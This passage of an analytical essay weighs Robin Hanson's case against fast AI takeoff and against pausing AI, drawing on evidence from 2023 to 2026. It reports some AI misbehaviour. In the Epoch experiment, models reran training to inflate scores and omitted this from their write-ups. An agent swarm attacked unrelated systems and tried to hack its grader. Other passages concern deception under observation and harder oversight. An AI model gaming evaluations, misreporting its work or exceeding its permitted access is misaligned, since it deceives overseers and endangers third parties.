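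Critics also cited faults that went undetected for years in widely used software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library that protected much of the internet, went unreported for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging tool, went unreported for more than seven. Only one or two people maintained the encryption library, so the careful testing Hanson expects from large companies may not happen everywhere it matters.

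The comparison with software faults works better for goals than for abilities. Heartbleed did nothing until someone exploited it, but a thousandfold growth in an AI's abilities would show in its test scores and the work it could do, and its owners would have strong commercial reasons to look. A bad goal could stay hidden much longer if the AI behaved well whenever it thought someone was checking.

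Hanson accepts that AIs may deceive people when they can get away with it. He says the same is true of humans, which is why we test them in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change quickly. In *AI risk, again* he also thought the next economic transition would take roughly a decade, which seemed long enough for standard testing to reveal alignment problems.

### Danger without foom

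Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought the most dangerous AIs of the next decade would be dangerous even without a foom. In a comment under Panickssery's post, he objected that Hanson treats AIs either as tools under predictable control or as beings with their own interests and rights. Miller worried about systems in between, which he compared to a film villain's henchmen, who are strong and willing but take orders too literally.

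In his example, a country in a crisis tells a cyberwarfare AI to reduce an enemy's ability to attack, and adds whatever limits its leaders think of in the moment. The AI follows those limits literally and hacks the control systems of power plants, dams, airports and subways. Millions die within hours, and the enemy releases a similar system in return.

Hanson's low estimate for foom doesn't apply to this scenario, which requires only an AI that can act by itself. Competition and liability law, the safeguards he relies on elsewhere, also do little to restrain a government at war.

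### Speed and breadth since 2023

In *AI risk, again*, Hanson called early 2023 an odd time to worry, because the chatbots of the time were so unlike the self-improving, broadly capable agents in the foom scenario. AI systems have since become much more like those agents.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people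 take to do the tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

Fast but not lumpy progress, in Hanson's sense, is a steady exponential. But progress has visibly sped up at least once. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin points to an index of about 40 benchmarks on which progress became two to three times faster after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration at about that time, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

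METR's newer tests support the warning. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of them useful. Hong, Burnham and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models real work from their office, including graphic design and research planning (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two scored 65 per cent. This is broad ability by the standards of 2023, but it is uneven.

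Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Projections from benchmark scores put the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time at 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times Google's figure.

### AI that improves AI

Foom depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence that it was doing so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis,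 and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, according to a simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Computing power also drives progress, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to L^½ × C^½. With C fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier discoveries get used up sooner.

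The same calculation can support either side. If each improvement makes AI better at finding the next, growth could compound, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, and Hanson has long argued that such feedback loops are common but rarely cause explosive growth. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the acceleration continues, the decade Hanson allows for noticing problems looks much too long.

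An experiment at Epoch AI shows that AI was still far from doing the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on two models that each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. A newer model that apparently remembered the published method did better but still fell short of it.

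This is only one research problem, and the models that attempted it were soon out of date. It is still some evidence that current AI hasn't found the kind of self-improvement method foom requires. AI can greatly speed up a research team without being able to replace it.

### Secrecy and competition

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can therefore misjudge how AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted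 to selected organisations in April 2026. The acceleration continues when internal models are included.

Still, secrets haven't given any company a large lead that outsiders can see. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch's index in October, with Google close behind. On cybersecurity, the best model that anyone could download matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. This fits Hanson's expectation of several similarly able competitors. But a six-month lead matters more as progress speeds up. At METR's doubling time, it amounts to about a threefold difference in time horizon.

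### Agents, goals and oversight

Hanson's doubt about agency has held up worst. According to Wiblin, by the end of 2025 programmers were leaving AI agents to work alone for 10 or 20 hours on a single short instruction. Companies built agents because customers wanted them. The step from tool to agent no longer looks like an obstacle, although these agents mostly pursue tasks that people set, and the foom story requires more than that.

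Some evidence also suggests that an AI can behave badly without its goals changing as it grows. In the Epoch experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. One write-up barely mentioned the reruns and the other left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The researchers caught it by checking the models' work, which they could not take at face value.

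OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example of the monitoring Hanson expected by an AI's owner. The company shelved the planned October release after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). However, the UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that overseeing frontier models is getting harder.

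Hanson asks whether an AI's owners would fail to see a radical change. A company might instead see the signs but disagree with its reviewers about what they mean, while its competitors carry on. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

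### Patel and Erdil on what comes next

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

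The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Even Erdil's figure is far above Hanson's "much less than one percent", but it covers only the speed and breadth of progress. If it replaces the first three assumptions in the table, and secrecy, harmful goals and owners who fail to notice each have a 40 per cent chance, the probability of foom is about 1.3 per cent. Someone certain of an explosion who kept the other three figures would put it at 6.4 per cent.

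## From 2023 to 2026: changing values and the case against a pause

In April 2023, Hanson opposed the Future of Life Institute's petition *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which almost 32,000 people eventually signed. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the companies didn't agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and work on existing systems could continue. The petition also called for developers to be liable for the harm their systems cause, which Hanson favours too.

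The companies carried on. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, because they were caught in a "race to the bottom".

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would track every GPU (the type of chip used to train AI) that was sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as training methods improved. He wanted them to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and he didn't expect governments to adopt his plan.

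### Waiting for concrete problems

Hanson's oldest objection is about timing. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that people would understand the problem better later, and that working on it early takes effort away from other things. Anyone who wants to act now therefore needs a strong reason. He applied this argument to regulation in a May 2023 magazine article quoted by Reason (2023). He wrote that future AIs may fail in new ways and need new controls, but asked "why try to design those now, so far in advance"?

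Yudkowsky answers that a failed first attempt at superhuman AI would leave no survivors to learn from it, and that a laboratory might cross the critical threshold without noticing. If he is right, the concrete problem Hanson is waiting for would come too late to be useful. Waiting makes more sense if small failures come before large ones.

Hanson also thought there was plenty of time. In his essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), he wrote that AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans on most job tasks. Even Ege Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is only 17 years after that essay.

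Small failures have since occurred. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

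Amodei agrees with Hanson that a pause made little sense in 2023. He thinks the models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers the models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and wants more time to use it.

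Hanson wanted people to wait to regulate AI until they knew how AIs fail, and by 2026 they knew a good deal about that. He could still reply that the right response to the swarm is a specific remedy, such as better isolation of test systems, rather than a general slowdown.

### Value drift with and without AI

Hanson also doubts that stopping AI would give people a future they would like. In an April 2023 blog post, he assumed that humans can adopt very different cultures, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably increase more than 50-fold in the next century or so.

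The result would be rapid value drift, a change that nobody chose in what a society or its descendants care about. At 50 times today's pace, a thousand years of cultural change would take 20 years. People would live to see younger generations who shared few of their values and had more power than they did.

Hanson thinks this is surprisingly close to the foom story. Foom is faster, its descendants are machines, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the humans it had displaced. But he admits property might not be safe in the slower story either, if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. That weakens the reassurance in his first Quillette essay, published the same month, which relies on law and property surviving the transition.

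Hanson asked readers how sure they were that human descendants would be much less likely than AIs to kill older generations. A reader objected that everyone dies in only one of the two stories.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, accepts for the sake of argument that human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards. He concludes that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to exert more control over it, including over future humans' values.

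Hanson usually replies by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone, even beings who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that nobody replaced them with someone else. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

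Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning drives most changes in values. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing all our arguments, so it is hard to see why we should copy their restraint. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling future people, and thinks those working on alignment should take that unease seriously. But he distinguishes between influencing which people come to exist and brainwashing people who already exist.

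In September 2025 Hanson used value drift to challenge Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had just come out. They argue that training reveals little about what a mind will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict from human evolution that people would enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's eventual wants would be similarly strange, and that it would kill us in pursuit of most of them.

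In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson objects that this reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. Human culture also shapes what people want, so by the same logic we should expect our grandchildren's grandchildren to be murderous and joyless. He thinks that training probably gives some evidence about later behaviour, and that people can probably influence AIs after the beginning too. People might have a long period in which to observe what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

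A reply in the comments compares undirected change to random changes to an engine's blueprint. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a working engine, but someone who understands engines can change the design and still produce one that works. Similarly, people who value joy can deliberately create others who value it, and the danger comes from leaving the outcome to chance.

The engine comparison explains why some changes are safe, but it doesn't show that changes in human culture are safe, since, according to Hanson, nobody directs it. Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to trust drift in human values more than AI training. Some of Hanson's readers suggested that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. Hanson sees much less difference, and much of the disagreement is about how large that difference is.

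### AIs as descendants

Hanson's August 2023 essay goes further and calls AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as whatever in that person shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. He says developers are giving AIs human tendencies towards friendship, art, law and liberty, which AIs will pass on to the AIs they help build. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, so he considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight AIs because they are strange.

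Hanson compares the fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case space settlers someday outnumber and kill those who stay. Before anyone has left, he argues, the settlers are some of our future descendants, and we have no general reason to side against them. He also thinks people who demand total alignment want AIs to be "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, from May 2023, he wrote that those most worried want to lock AIs down far more than we accept for most humans and organisations.

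Hanson calls this attitude othering, which means treating a group as outsiders to be feared or controlled because it is different. Carlsmith quotes him saying that the best single explanation for disagreement about AI is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". Hanson (2026) made the point again on 25 September, in a post titled *Don't Other AIs*.

Carlsmith replies that fear of difference is sometimes justified. It is reasonable to fear a neighbour who likes murder, and liberal tolerance has never required anyone to ignore such a difference. He adds that people like Yudkowsky generally care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and don't object to minds made of silicon.

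Yudkowsky warned in TIME that developers might create AIs that are conscious, ought to have rights and shouldn't be owned. He concluded that developers should stop if they can't tell whether they are doing this. The worry about slavery can therefore support a pause as well as greater freedom for AIs.

Hanson's broad definition of genes doesn't settle whether AIs will inherit human values or only learn to write about them convincingly. It also doesn't imply that people ought to do whatever natural selection favours. One of Hanson's readers accepted that AIs will be our descendants but pointed out that we don't let children drive until they are mature enough. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, also treats superintelligent AIs as possible "worthy descendants" but says there is a significant chance that they would drive humanity extinct. It recommends designing them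 to be humble and cautious.

In 2026 Hanson wrote that we should expect our AI descendants to disagree with us and to win conflicts with us. He accepted that they might kill their ancestors but said we should hardly expect it. When a reader objected that evolution is full of such cases, he replied that expecting an event means giving it more than a 50 per cent chance. By that definition, someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance doesn't expect it, but that chance would still be a strong reason to slow down. Hanson's argument needs the risk to be small, as he thinks it is for foom, and calling AIs our descendants doesn't show that it is small.

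### Blocked technologies

In the August 2023 essay, Hanson also complains that the world has held back too many promising technologies, including nuclear energy and genetic engineering. He thinks using them more freely would have caused a few more accidents but made the world better overall.

In 2026 he turned this into a general argument against pausing AI. Opponents of big changes have often blocked them in some region for a time, and on average those regions have done badly as a result. Critics say AI is different because it is faster, more powerful or likely to take people's jobs. He replies that most big changes were unprecedented in some way, so he wants concrete reasons to expect this one to be unusually bad. He would use insurance to deal with lost jobs and liability law to discourage the worst outcomes.

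One reader replied that when opponents of a change are right, they usually stop it, so the changes that did happen would look good even if many fears were justified. Hanson can partly answer this by comparing regions, because a technology that one country blocks often goes ahead in another. This works less well for technologies that almost every country restricts, such as human cloning.

Another reader pointed out that a pause on AI would be global, while Hanson's evidence is regional. A country that blocks a technology alone can lose business to its neighbours, and a worldwide pause would avoid that loss. But the country can also see what it is missing by looking at its neighbours. If every country paused, people might take much longer to discover that the pause was a mistake.

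Hanson also argues that blocked technologies typically stay blocked until some outside force intervenes. He says we haven't seen a committee that could hold back a change until it seems good and then allow it. When a reader asked for an example of an indefinite block, he named nuclear energy. The reader answered that the United States, China and France each have dozens of working reactors, and Hanson replied that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger.

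Matthew Barnett, who argued against a long pause in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a clearer example. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, which became part of a plan to close every reactor. But Barnett also listed moratoriums that ended quickly. In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they agreed on safety rules and resumed the work. This comes close to what Hanson says we haven't seen, although the biologists were a small group acting voluntarily and had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

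People who favour AI development disagree about whether it would restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), by the pseudonymous wolajacy, argues that current progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let someone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

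### What a pause would require

Most participants in the 2023 debate thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause meant. They discussed four main versions:

| Proposal | When it would end | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | After a fixed period | Chips keep improving, so AI may jump ahead when training resumes |
| Pause just before AI becomes dangerous | Before less careful rivals catch up | Nobody may recognise the right moment |
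| Pause until regulators are ready | When they can test and approve new models | They may never approve anything, or an AI may deceive them |
| Total stop | No set date | Training becomes cheaper and harder to police |

Supporters broadly agreed that enforcing a pause would require governments to ban training above a certain amount of computing power and track the most advanced chips. Governments would also have to refuse to sell those chips to countries that stayed out of the agreement.

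Hanson finds the powers needed for a global pause alarming, and Barnett's figures help explain why. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive, a little over three halvings, or about seven to ten years, would cancel the increase. Better algorithms could cancel it sooner. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result had been halving about every nine months, and that rate would cancel a tenfold increase in two and a half years. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

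The entrepreneur Max Hodak made the same objection in November 2026, after a fellow panelist, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, called for a pause. Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

David Manheim, who supported international limits in the 2023 debate, thought this fear was exaggerated. He agreed that governments couldn't enforce an immediate pause, but wanted them to start monitoring computing power, apply existing laws to AI and negotiate a treaty restricting dangerous models. He cited the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, neither of which led to a world dictatorship. However, those chemicals are easier to give up than a technology many governments consider vital to their power.

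Nora Belrose, whose essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* was part of the same debate, doubted that a global pause would happen. She put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if one succeeded, but the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent. On those figures, a successful pause is much more dangerous than the problem it is meant to solve. Someone who put the AI risk at 40 per cent and the risk of tyranny at 2 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion.

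Belrose and Hanson also agree that a pause would teach us little, because most knowledge about AI comes from experience with it. Belrose pointed out that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she thought much of their theory had turned out badly.

This objection is weaker against a short pause in training than against a ban on AI research. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left GPT-4 available to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two with today's much more capable models could greatly reduce the risk. Hanson's objection would eventually apply to a long pause, since researchers can't observe the failures of models that nobody has built.

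### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

Hanson opposes slowing AI even though he now believes that too much cultural change is harming the world. His blog in autumn 2026 was largely about that harm, and included a post called *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. In another post, he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

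Hanson responds to the apparent contradiction by saying that he sees little prospect of greatly slowing change overall, and little reason to block a few changes at random. The first part is consistent with his other views, since someone can worry about rapid change and still doubt that anyone can slow it much.

The second part is harder to defend, because on Hanson's own assumptions AI isn't a random change. He thinks culture changes at roughly the pace of the economy, and AI is now the leading candidate for making the economy grow many times faster. If fast cultural change is the problem, slowing AI would probably help more than slowing anything else. Hanson could reply that the problem is untested change, and that markets constantly test AI products. But customers test whether a product is useful to them, which is weak evidence about whether the culture it helps create will last.

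### Pause proposals in late 2026

By 2026 people inside the AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. In July employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when it came out, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,386. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

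The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a pause possible, but they don't ask for a pause itself. Hanson's argument for waiting has less force against this request, because a verification system takes time to build and building one doesn't commit anyone to using it. His fear of the powers involved still applies. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

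Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says training would continue throughout, but developers would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

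Other major developers backed his call, while policymakers had mixed reactions, as White reported that month in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei's third step depends on China's cooperation, but he also wants to preserve the American lead in AI, which gives China a reason to distrust the plan.

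Companies have also held back individual models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding back a release protects the public from a bad product, but it doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. More than 134,000 people have signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The poll shows that many Americans would welcome slower progress, but it didn't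 measure whether they would accept the monitoring that a lasting ban would require.
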